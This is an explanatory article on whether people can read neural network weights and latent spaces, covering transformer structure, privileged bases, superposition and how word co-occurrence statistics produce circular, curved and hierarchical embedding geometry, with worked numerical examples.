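# Can people read the weights and latent spaces of neural networks?

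## What a trained network stores, and what it would mean to read it

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or numbers that stand for words, multiplies and adds them through a series of layers, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for every possible next word. A training program chooses the settings. It runs the network on examples, measures how far the output is from the right one, adjusts every setting slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this millions of times. What the network has learned from the data is stored in the settings. Engineers can open the file of settings and look at any number in it, but the numbers have no labels, and the people who trained the network usually cannot say what a given number is for.

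Interpretability research tries to find out what a trained network stores. Its mechanistic branch studies the computation inside the network as well as its inputs and outputs. The effort is older than today's systems. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), goes back to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work. Hinton showed that a network can learn to spread a concept over several units while single units still pick up recognisable features. Researchers still disagree about whether to study single units or patterns across many units.

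### Weights and activations

A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units (so called because they are neither input nor output) and one output, y:

h₁ = ReLU(1·x₁ − 1·x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(−1·x₁ + 1·x₂)

y = 1·h₁ + 1·h₂

Each hidden unit multiplies the inputs by fixed numbers, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. That last step, ReLU, is a common choice of nonlinearity. Without some nonlinearity, a stack of layers could compute only what a single round of multiplying and adding can.

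| Input (x₁, x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, 4) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (5, 5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The six multipliers (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1) are the weights, or parameters. Training sets them, and they are the same in every row of the table. The values of h₁ and h₂ are activations, which depend on the input. Real networks also add a constant to each unit's total, and these constants are parameters too.

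One way to find out what a unit does is to switch it off, which researchers call ablation. With h₁ held at zero, the input (3, 1) gives 0 instead of 2, while (1, 4) still gives 3. So h₁ affects the output only when the first input is the larger one. In a language model, researchers often measure the effect of ablation by the change in loss, the quantity that training reduces. The loss is high when the model gave little probability to the word that actually came next.

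### A transformer in outline

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, a type of network that processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). A table of embeddings gives each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. At each position in the text, this vector starts the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

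The layers alternate between two kinds. An attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector at "it" can take in information from a noun earlier in the sentence. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, also called a feed-forward layer, works on each position separately. Like the small network above, it multiplies by weights, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies by weights again. People usually mean the MLP layer's hidden units when they refer to a language model's neurons. According to Elhage and colleagues, a layer typically has four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. After the last layer, a table turns the stream's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities.

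Because every layer adds, the vector at the end is a sum:

final vector = embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs

This makes transformers easier to analyze, because one can examine what each term contributed to a prediction. The sum leaves out some rescaling steps between layers, which complicate the calculation but don't change the basic idea.

### Latent space, direction and cosine

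Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, three fix a point in a room, and 4,096 activations fix a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. The latent space at some place in a network is the space of all the activation vectors that could occur there. In the small network it is the plane of (h₁, h₂), and the input (3, 1) lands at the point (2, 0). Since at least one of the two units is always at zero, every input lands on one of two half-lines, and the rest of the plane is empty. The residual stream may have only hundreds of dimensions in a small language model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

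A direction in such a space can represent a property of the input. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives a toy example of three neurons whose average activations across contexts involving cats are (0.8, 0, 0.35). The arrow from the origin to that point is a candidate "cat direction". This direction combines two neurons, the first and the third.

The dot product compares a new activation vector with this direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Dividing it by the lengths of both vectors gives the cosine, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. For an activation of (0.4, 0.1, 0.2), the dot product with the cat direction is 0.39 and the cosine is 0.97. For (0, 0.9, 0.1), the cosine is 0.04. Neurons also compute dot products. Before the cut-off at zero, h₁ in the small network is the dot product of the input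 with (1, −1), so it measures how far the input extends along that direction.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly always almost perpendicular, which is not true in three dimensions. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in d dimensions has a typical size of 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a short derivation. If we rotate the space until one direction lies along the first axis, the angle between the two doesn't change, so the cosine is the first coordinate of the other direction's unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so each square averages 1/d. The square root gives the typical size. This is 0.58 in three dimensions, 0.051 in 384 dimensions (about 3 degrees either side of a right angle), and about 0.016 in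 4,096 dimensions (less than one degree). Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) call the near-perpendicularity of random vectors folklore, and they worked out the exact distributions behind it in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*.

A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are all exactly perpendicular to one another. *High-Dimensional Vector Semantics* (2018) notes that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. By a rough calculation from the normal curve, 50,000 directions drawn at random in 4,096 dimensions have a better than nine in ten chance of all being within 6 degrees of perpendicular to one another. A network could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions, with only slight overlaps between them (superposition).

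The 1/√d rule holds for random vectors centred on zero, but real activations may not be centred on zero. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) states that dominant average effects must be removed before the rule applies. If all the vectors at some layer share a large common component, any two of them will have a high cosine whatever the text was about. Once that component is removed, a cosine of 0.1 in 4,096 dimensions is about six times the typical chance value.

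### Whether the coordinate axes mean anything

The obvious way to read a vector is one coordinate at a time. Whether that makes sense depends on where in the network the vector comes from.

Rotating the residual stream changes every coordinate but preserves all lengths and angles. Every layer reads the stream by multiplying it by one table of weights and writes to it through another. Rotating all these tables to match the stream cancels the change, so the output stays the same. *SliceGPT* (2024), a method for shrinking language models, relies on a theorem to this effect, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a model rotated in this way gives identical outputs for any text. Two files with entirely different numbers can thus compute the same function. However, many transformers have a rescaling step that subtracts the average of the coordinates, and *Output-aware Residual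 Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this singles out one direction. *SliceGPT* removes the problem by folding the subtraction into the neighbouring weights.

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tested the rotation on a 200-million-parameter model, after replacing the rescaling step with one that treats all axes alike. The loss barely changed from its baseline of about 3.02 nats (a unit of information). Retraining the model from a different random start changed it more.

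MLP neurons are different because their nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. In the small network, the input (3, 1) gives totals of 2 and −2 before the cut-off at zero. Rotating these by 45 degrees turns them into 2.83 and 0. The cut-off now has nothing to remove, so rotating back restores 2 and −2, and the output is 0 instead of 2. The rotated network returns 0 for every input. The rotation itself preserved the information in the totals, but applying the cut-off along the wrong axes destroyed the computation. Researchers say that a space whose axes matter in this way has a "privileged basis".

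In theory, then, the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, but in trained models some of them stand out. In the model that Elhage, Lasenby and Olah studied, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that reached extreme values. If the axes were arbitrary, a large feature should be spread across all d coordinates, with roughly 1/√d of its size on each. They ruled out the rescaling step as the cause, found strong evidence against rounding errors, and provisionally blamed Adam, a widely used rule for updating weights that adjusts the step for each weight separately. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explain why Adam is a plausible cause. Rotating a network's parameters before training and undoing the rotation afterwards makes no difference to the final model under plain gradient descent, but it does under Adam.

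Extreme values along an axis don't establish that the axis has a meaning. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stream's axes recur from one model to the next, using 12 language models and 627 sentences. They used some of the sentences to match each unit in one model with its best-correlated unit in another, then measured the correlation on the rest. The correlation averaged 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 pairs, so the difference is unlikely to be chance, but it is very small, and a rotation fitted to improve the match did far better. Reading the stream one coordinate at a time is therefore only slightly better than reading random directions, and it misses most of what is there. There is a better case for starting with individual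 MLP neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical account of why networks trained on hard tasks resemble each other, also places a transformer's preferred axes outside the stream, in the MLP and attention layers. Even so, a preferred axis may respond to several unrelated things.

### Naming, predicting and explaining

People who claim to have read part of a network can mean quite different things by it, and it helps to grade the claims.

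The weakest kind of reading is *naming*, which attaches a label to a part of the network. Barez and colleagues describe a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero on every other word. "Blue" is a fair name for it, at least on the texts tested so far.

*Predicting* means using such a description to forecast something nobody has observed yet, either the part's activation on new inputs or the effect of altering it. If the "blue" neuron is labelled correctly, forcing its activation up should make blue-related words more likely in the output. Barez and colleagues ask for this kind of test before they accept that the neuron corresponds to the concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network largely by prediction. By its definition, people understand a network if knowing its mechanisms lets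 them forecast its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal.

*Explaining* a part of a network means accounting for the computation it belongs to, from what drives the part to how it affects the output. The small network has a complete explanation. One hidden unit outputs the difference when x₁ is larger, the other outputs it when x₂ is larger, and their sum is the gap between the two inputs, |x₁ − x₂|, for any pair of numbers. Explanations of large models are usually partial. Barez and colleagues warn that someone may correctly show that a certain MLP layer retrieves facts about Paris and still miss other routes by which the same facts reach the output.

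Looking at the raw numbers achieves none of the three, except in toy models. Part of the problem is quantity, since a modern system has millions of neurons and trillions of weights, according to Astral Codex Ten. But a smaller file would not be much more legible. A weight links one unit to another and can't be interpreted without knowing what the two units respond to, which requires running the network on data. In the residual stream, a rotation could also change every number without changing what the model does.

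Even if someone knows what both ends of every connection represent, a large connection can mislead them about what the model will predict. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, rewritten as about 331 million direct connections between tokens, text positions, learned features and outputs. The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting a final "E" after "IN". Yet the largest direct connection from "IN" to any output leads to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Other routes through the model outweigh this connection. Connections like this seem to be a by-product of passing so many of them through a stream of 256 dimensions.

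The researchers then ablated connections and recorded the average change in loss. They found helpful and harmful connections at every size, so picking out the largest weights does not reliably find the ones that matter. It does sometimes work. A feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights on the Chinese full stop and on the first bytes of Chinese characters. Another feature was easy to name because it was active almost only at line breaks in repetitive code declarations, but its incoming weights did not explain this behavior. The weight from the line-break token was one of many weak ones, and the largest weights came from positions in the text. These position weights did not explain the feature either. When the researchers added in a second route from the same positions, through attention, the two contributions summed to a roughly constant amount wherever the token appeared.

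## How word statistics become weights and shapes

Individual weights in a language model are hard to interpret, but for some much simpler networks, researchers can use the statistics of the training data to calculate what all the weights will be after training. The calculation explains how counts of which words occur together can lead a network to represent the months as a circle or animals as a family tree.

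### Linear networks learn the strongest patterns first

A linear network only multiplies and adds; it has no cut-off at zero or any other nonlinearity. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), worked out how such a network with one hidden layer learns which properties belong to which things. Here is a small example of that kind of data:

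| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any such table can be split into singular modes. Each mode pairs a pattern over the items with a pattern over the properties and has a strength, called the singular value. Multiplying each pair of patterns by its strength and adding the results gives back the table exactly.

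The strongest mode here has a singular value of √7, or 2.65. It gives all four items the same number, and among the properties, its largest number is for "grows", which all four share. The next mode has a singular value of √3, or 1.73. It is positive for the two animals and negative for the two plants, and it mainly contrasts moving with having roots. Two weaker modes, each with a singular value of 1, separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

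If the weights start out small and the inputs are uncorrelated, each mode grows almost independently of the others. Let s be the full strength of a mode and u the strength that the network has learned so far. In suitable units of time, u grows at the rate

2u(s − u)

Growth is slow at first because u is close to zero, then speeds up and stops when u reaches s. Strong modes grow faster than weak ones. Starting from u = 0.001, the strongest mode in the example reaches half its strength at time 1.5, the animal–plant mode at 2.2 and the two weakest modes at 3.5. The network therefore separates animals from plants well before it separates the canary from the salmon.

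After training, each of the two layers holds √s of every mode, because √s · √s = s. The first layer gives each item a vector with one coordinate per mode: (0.81, 0.66, 0.71, 0) for the canary, (0.81, 0.66, −0.71, 0) for the salmon and (0.81, −0.66, 0, 0.71) for the oak. (Rotating all the vectors together makes no difference if the second layer rotates with them.) The dot product is 0.59 between the canary and the salmon but only 0.23 between the canary and the oak. The two animals end up close together because they share properties, even though the table has no column for "animal".

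### Pairs of neighbouring tokens

Elhage and colleagues began their framework for transformers with a model that has an embedding table and an output table but no layers in between. The current token's vector goes straight to the output table, so the score of each possible next token is the dot product of that vector and the candidate's vector in the output table. The model has no access to earlier tokens, so the best it can do is learn the probability of each token given the one before it. Training makes the product of the two tables approximate the logarithms of these probabilities. In text where "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", training raises the score of "Obama" after "Barack" until the model gives it a probability close to 1.

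A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, while two tables of 1,000-dimensional vectors contain only 100 million numbers, so the model can't store every pair separately. In larger transformers, each layer adds its contribution to the residual stream, so the same direct path from embedding to output remains.

### What word2vec factorises

Word2vec, a method that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues published in 2013, learns from words that occur near each other, in either order. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (Allen, 2022) describes how it works. A program moves through a text one word at a time, treating each word as the target and the words around it as context. In the version that theorists have studied most, every word has two vectors, w as a target and c as context. For each target-context pair in the text, the program also draws k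 random words, typically 5 to 20. Training raises the dot product w·c for real pairs and lowers it for random ones. Users normally keep only the w vectors.

In 2014 Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed which dot products this procedure aims at. Suppose the text contains N pairs in all. A particular pair then turns up N·P(w, c) times in the text, where P(w, c) is its share of all pairs, and the random draws produce it about k·N·P(w)·P(c) times. The model converts the dot product x into a probability that the pair is real, using the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The loss is lowest when this probability equals the true share of real occurrences. Solving for x gives

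w·c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w)·P(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is zero when two words occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive when they do so more often. With k = 5, a pair that occurs eight times as often as chance is real in 8 out of 13 cases, so its dot product should be log(8/5), or 0.47. A pair at chance level should get −log 5, or −1.61.

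If we write these target values in a table with one row per target word and one column per context word, training amounts to approximating that table by the product of two much narrower ones. This is called matrix factorisation. Levy and Goldberg call it implicit because the program never builds the large table. Word2vec is therefore closely related to count-based methods, which had built such tables explicitly for decades.

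Mikolov's team introduced the random draws to save computing time, but Allen points out that they also changed what the vectors learn. Without the draws, w·c would approach the logarithm of P(c|w), the probability of the context word given the target, which is close to what the transformer without layers learns. Allen also notes that the vectors can't fully match the formula. An exact match needs at least as many dimensions as the table's rank (the number of independent patterns in it), which is typically the size of the dictionary, over 100,000 words. Word vectors have between 100 and 1,000 dimensions.

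### The patterns that fit into the vectors

So which patterns does a vector with a few hundred dimensions keep? Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, answer this with a result that Karkada and three other researchers had published a year earlier. They replace PMI with a similar quantity:

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

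Here Pᵢⱼ is the probability that words i and j occur together, and PᵢPⱼ is the probability expected by chance. For a pair that occurs 1.5 times as often as chance, M* is 0.40 and PMI is 0.41. The two measures differ more for a pair at eight times chance, where M* is 1.56 and PMI is 2.08. For a pair that never occurs together, PMI is minus infinity while M* is −2, so M* is easier to approximate with finite vectors.

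The earlier result is that running word2vec is approximately the same as searching for vectors whose dot products come as close as possible to the entries of M*, measured by squared error. The best such vectors come from the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern that gives each word a number, such that multiplying the table by the pattern returns the same pattern scaled by a factor, the eigenvalue. Eigenvectors play the part here that singular modes play in the linear network. With d dimensions, the embedding keeps the d patterns with the largest eigenvalues:

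coordinate m of word i = (number that eigenvector m gives to word i) × √|eigenvalue m|

The square root appears again because a dot product multiplies two coordinates, so each word's coordinate is scaled by only the root of the strength. The eigenvectors of the table become the principal components of the embeddings, the perpendicular directions along which the word vectors vary most.

### Four seasons on a ring

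A table for four words is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that M* is 1 for a season paired with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.4 for opposite ones. In the order winter, spring, summer, autumn, the eigenvectors and eigenvalues are:

| Pattern | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter against summer | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Spring against autumn | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1.4 |
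| All alike | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Alternating | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

Multiplying the table by (1, 0, −1, 0) confirms the first row. The result is 1 − (−0.4) = 1.4 for winter, 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for spring, −1.4 for summer and 0 for autumn, which is the original pattern times 1.4.

A two-dimensional embedding keeps the two patterns with eigenvalue 1.4. After scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying by √1.4, winter lies at (0.84, 0), spring at (0, 0.84), summer at (−0.84, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.84). The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although the method was not given their order. Since the two eigenvalues are equal, any rotation of this circle fits the table just as well, and the coordinates in another training run could be quite different.

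The dot products between these points no longer match the original table:

| Pair | Original M* | From two dimensions | Lost with "all alike" | Lost with "alternating" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A season with itself | 1 | 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Neighbours | 0.2 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Opposites | −0.4 | −0.7 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Each row sums to 1 (0.7 + 0.25 + 0.05). The compression keeps the order of the seasons, and most of what it discards is the fact that any two seasons have something in common. Winter and spring look unrelated in this embedding, with a dot product of 0, although the text pairs them more often than chance. Someone with only the vectors could recover the cycle but not the original counts.

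### Why months form a loop

The seasons landed on a circle because each entry in their table depended only on how far apart two seasons were. Karkada and colleagues call this translation symmetry and propose that it holds approximately for many groups of words. For example, January and March should occur together about as often as June and August, relative to how common the words are, because both pairs are two months apart. The researchers tested this on 3.37 million English Wikipedia articles, containing 2.72 billion words. They counted pairs of words up to 16 positions apart, with nearer pairs counting for more. The entries in the table for the months did depend mainly on the interval between months, and fell off roughly exponentially as it grew.

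The table's symmetry determines its eigenvectors. If we rename every month as the following one, the table stays the same, so shifting an eigenvector by one month must give another eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. Waves that fit a whole number of times into the year have this property, because a shifted cosine is a mixture of a cosine and a sine of the same frequency. Each frequency therefore has a cosine and a sine with equal eigenvalues (for an even number of words, the highest frequency has only a cosine). Plotting the cosine against the sine gives a circle. In the seasons example, the patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) are a cosine and a sine sampled four times a year.

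The theory also gives the size of each wave. For many evenly spaced words on a ring with exponential decay, wave number n has amplitude

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

where σ measures how slowly the co-occurrence falls off with distance. The amplitude shrinks as n grows, so the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and come first among the principal components. With a large σ, wave number n has about 1/n of the amplitude of the first. This is why a flat picture of the months, which shows only the first two components, is a circle. The third component belongs to a wave that goes up and down twice a year, and adding it bends the circle into a saddle, like the rim of a Pringles crisp. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had already found circles in the hidden layer of a linear network when they trained it on artificial data with a periodic structure, as Karkada and colleagues note. The new work finds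 the symmetry in ordinary text.

### Why years form a rippled curve

Years don't repeat, so a line of years has two ends. The eigenvectors are still waves, but because of the ends they no longer fit a whole number of times into the period. The slowest wave runs broadly from one end of the period to the other. The next has the same sign at both ends and the opposite sign in the middle. Plotted against each other, these two waves form an open horseshoe. Faster waves add ripples, which become visible when a plot includes more components. Researchers had seen such ripples in language models before anyone could explain them. In this theory, they are the later terms of the same series.

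Plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the figure that a point traces when it swings at one frequency horizontally and at another vertically. Word embeddings for the years 1700 to 2020 had this shape, with kinks at the two world wars. So many Wikipedia articles deal with the war years that the counts for those years depend on more than the distance between dates, which weakens the symmetry.

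Places work similarly in two dimensions. The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues had no formula for the eigenvectors and computed them numerically from a table whose entries depended only on the distance between states. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the map, and real embeddings showed much the same patterns. A few of these slow waves can approximate a coordinate, which is why linear probes can read dates and latitudes from the embeddings.

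### The match with language models

The theory is about word embeddings, but the researchers also looked for its predicted shapes in Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google with about two billion parameters. They gave it short prompts such as "The month of the year is April" and took the residual stream vector at the last token. The months formed a loop and the years a rippled curve, as in the word embeddings. The leading patterns for the states also resembled the map-based ones, once the researchers left out one component that separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

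Gemma splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 had similar vectors, which one wouldn't expect from counts of whole words. "May" was out of place in the word embeddings because it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when they computed the components. When they gave Gemma the month names without a sentence, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. In a sentence, it moved towards its place on the circle over successive layers. Word embeddings can't make that correction because they have only one vector per word.

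The evidence for word embeddings is somewhat indirect. The researchers computed the eigenvectors of M* and applied the formula instead of running word2vec on Wikipedia. Their experiments therefore test whether the statistics have the right symmetry, and they rely on the 2025 result for the claim that word2vec would learn the same vectors. The curves for months and years also use a value of σ fitted to the Wikipedia counts. With that value, the predicted frequencies and relative amplitudes agree with the embeddings, but the absolute amplitudes usually do not. The simple version of the theory assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the Wikipedia table has about as many negative ones as positive ones. The evidence for Gemma is only the resemblance, with no derivation to explain it.

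### Erasing the month pairs

The circle of months remains even without the counts of month pairs. Karkada and colleagues set every month–month entry of M* to zero, as if the months occurred together exactly as often as chance would predict. With 1,000 dimensions and a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months (again without "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between them came close to the erased entries. The paper's abstract describes the test as removing all sentences in which two months occur together, but the appendix describes only the narrower change to M*. Those sentences stayed in the corpus and still contributed to the counts between months and other words.

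The information is still present in how often each month occurs with other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", while "beach" occurs more often with "August". Each month has its own profile of seasonal words, and neighbouring months have similar profiles.

As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 seasonal words, including the months, are spread evenly around the year, and M* for any two of them is the cosine of the angle between them. The leading patterns are then a cosine and a sine that repeat once a year, each with an eigenvalue of 500. Erasing the 144 entries among the twelve months subtracts from the table a block whose largest eigenvalue is 6. This barely changes the leading patterns, so they still put the months on the circle.

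This effect depends on compression. In the idealised theory, vectors with as many dimensions as there are words would reproduce the erased entries as zeros, and the circle would disappear. Vectors with fewer dimensions can't fit the zeros without giving up patterns that thousands of other entries support, so they fill in the erased entries to match those patterns.

The researchers also tried to restore the order with a far smaller vocabulary. The twelve months plus ten strongly seasonal words were enough, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" didn't work. The reconstruction error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of added words, and it fell faster with the most seasonal words than with random ones. The months' position depends more on the rest of the vocabulary than on the months' own counts, so someone reading the network may not find the cause of a shape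 in the place where the shape appears.

### Analogies

Word vectors became famous for arithmetic in which subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" often gives a result closest to "queen". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) also derives this pattern from co-occurrence, for words that differ in yes-or-no attributes rather than in position on a ring or line.

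They assume that each attribute independently affects which words occur together. In the simplest case, two words that agree on an attribute occur together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that disagree occur together 1 − s times as often. With s = 0.5, the factors are 1.5 and 0.5. A pair's count is a product of such factors, one for each attribute. PMI is a logarithm, so it turns the product into a sum. The logarithms of 1.5 and 0.5 are 0.41 and −0.69, which can be written as −0.14 + 0.55 and −0.14 − 0.55. Apart from the constant −0.14, each attribute thus adds 0.55 when two words agree and subtracts 0.55 when they disagree. If each word's vector has a coordinate of +√0.55 or −√0.55 (±0.74) for each attribute, the dot product of two vectors is exactly this sum.

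If the first coordinate stands for royal and the second for female, the words are:

- king: (0.74, −0.74)
- man: (−0.74, −0.74)
- woman: (−0.74, 0.74)
- queen: (0.74, 0.74)

King minus man plus woman is (0.74, 0.74), which is the vector for queen. In the model, this analogy holds exactly, however strong or weak the individual attributes are. It fails if the embedding starts from the raw ratios P(i, j)/(P(i)P(j)) instead of their logarithms. The table of ratios has extra eigenvectors for combinations of attributes, such as being both royal and female, and these distort the parallelograms once the embedding has enough dimensions to include them.

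Korchinski and colleagues tested this with 10,000 words from Wikipedia and a standard set of 19,544 analogies in 13 families, such as plurals and nationalities. Embeddings from the logarithms did better than those from the raw ratios, and their accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions grew, as the model predicts. The model also explains an earlier finding that analogies still work when researchers delete all sentences that contain both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". They still work because the attribute that separates the two words also affects the statistics of many other words, as with the months.

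Real words don't have neat, independent attributes, so the parallelograms in real embeddings are only approximate. The usual way of scoring analogies hides some of the error. According to Allen, it excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers, so "queen" can be chosen even if the result of the arithmetic is closer to "king".

### Family trees

General and specific words give another shape. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) took a tree of concepts from WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things. They found that the average M* of two words falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between them in the tree. For example, "tree" and "plant" occur together more often than "tree" and "organism".

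They then proved that if M* depends only on that distance and every branch of the tree divides in two, the eigenvectors line up with the branches. This happens because swapping the two branches below any node leaves the table unchanged. The leading eigenvector gives all words the same sign, the next one splits the tree at the root, and later ones split smaller and smaller branches.

For one family of organisms, they fitted a decay of 1.967·e^(−1.235·steps). Applying it to the seven words organism, plant, animal, flower, tree, bird and fish gives a leading pattern with an eigenvalue of about 3.5. The eigenvalue is 2.7 for the split between the plant words and the animal words, and 1.8 for each of the splits between bird and fish and between flower and tree. The linear network in the first example learned broad distinctions before fine ones for a similar reason: a distinction between large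 groups explains more entries of the table.

Because the two patterns have the same eigenvalue, 1.8, any rotation of them into each other fits equally well. An actual component may therefore mix "bird against fish" with "flower against tree". Someone reading the components one by one would see a direction with two unrelated meanings, although the plane that contains both patterns is regular.

Nava and Wyart report finding the predicted order of splits in both word embeddings and the output vectors of Gemma 2B. Kiho Park and colleagues had earlier proposed that language models have hierarchical geometry because it is useful. If the difference between bird and fish is perpendicular to the direction for "animal", a model can change which animal it writes about without changing whether it writes about an animal. Nava and Wyart argue that word statistics produce approximately the same arrangement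 without any special mechanism for hierarchies. Their theory describes averages, however, and individual word pairs deviate from them. They also tested only nouns without competing senses, which leaves out the ambiguous words common in ordinary text.

### What pair counts leave out

In these theories each word has one vector, while a transformer computes a new vector for a word each time it occurs. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured how well averages can describe that process. For each pair of tokens, they recorded how much attention the first gives the second on average across a large body of text. They then used these fixed averages in place of the model's real attention to predict the average vector of each of the 1,000 most frequent tokens in every layer. They also tried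 plain co-occurrence counts in place of the attention averages, and a version in which each token had no surrounding words. The table gives the average cosine between predicted and actual vectors, with the component that all vectors share removed.

| Information about surrounding words | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.82 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.26 |
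| None | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Of the alternatives, co-occurrence counts came closest to the attention averages in the two smaller models, but they were only slightly better than using no surrounding words. Adler and colleagues attribute the very low figure for Qwen to a numerical instability in the first layer. The experiment leaves the trained embeddings and MLP layers in place, and these may already contain much of what the model learned from word pairs. The results therefore show that co-occurrence is a poor substitute for attention, but provide little evidence about where the embeddings got their shape.

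A second experiment followed three models of the Pythia family, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. The researchers replaced the attention of these models with a version that uses average attention to the tokens present and ignores their order. During roughly the first 100 steps, this changed the loss by no more than a few thousandths of a nat, even though the loss had already fallen by more than three nats. What the models had learned about context up to then depended on which tokens were present and not on how they were arranged. From about step 128 the two versions drifted apart. At the end of training, the larger models predicted text better than the smaller ones, but with averaged attention all three did about equally well. The advantage of size thus came from processing that depends on the particular context. (The substitution covered frequent tokens only, about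 65 per cent of positions in the text.)

Nearly every long passage in the training data is unique and has a single next word, so most passages share no continuation with any other. This raises a different difficulty for statistical accounts of meaning, which usually say that two contexts get similar vectors because similar words follow them. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, point out that for data like this, in which each input has one label and all labels are equally common, existing theory predicts an end state without any meaning, where all inputs with the same label share one vector and the vectors for different labels are equally far apart.

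They trained small transformers on artificial languages. In the simplest one, each input named a shade of red or blue and a variant of one of four shapes, and the label combined the colour and shape, such as RED_CIRCLE. Nothing in the training signal relates RED_CIRCLE more closely to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR, but early in training the vectors clustered by colour and shape. Much later, in models with enough capacity, this structure faded and the vectors approached the equal spacing that the theory predicts.

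Counts of how often each token occurs with each label may still explain the early clusters. Each whole input has only one label, but a single token such as DARK_RED occurs with four. The table of counts therefore contains a pattern for colour and a pattern for shape, and a linear network would learn both. Single-token counts would not be enough for languages in which only combinations of tokens carry meaning.

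In one such language, text consists of blocks of three binary digits. The first two are coin flips, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Any two digits in a block agree half the time, as they would by chance, so every entry of M* is zero and an embedding built from it contains no information. But anyone who knows the first two digits and where the block begins can predict the third with certainty.

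A good predictor of such a text has to keep track of the state of its source. The belief state is the set of probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the source's possible hidden states after reading the text so far. With three hidden states, it is three numbers that add up to 1, which can be plotted as a point in a triangle. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule. For some sources, the reachable points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller scales.

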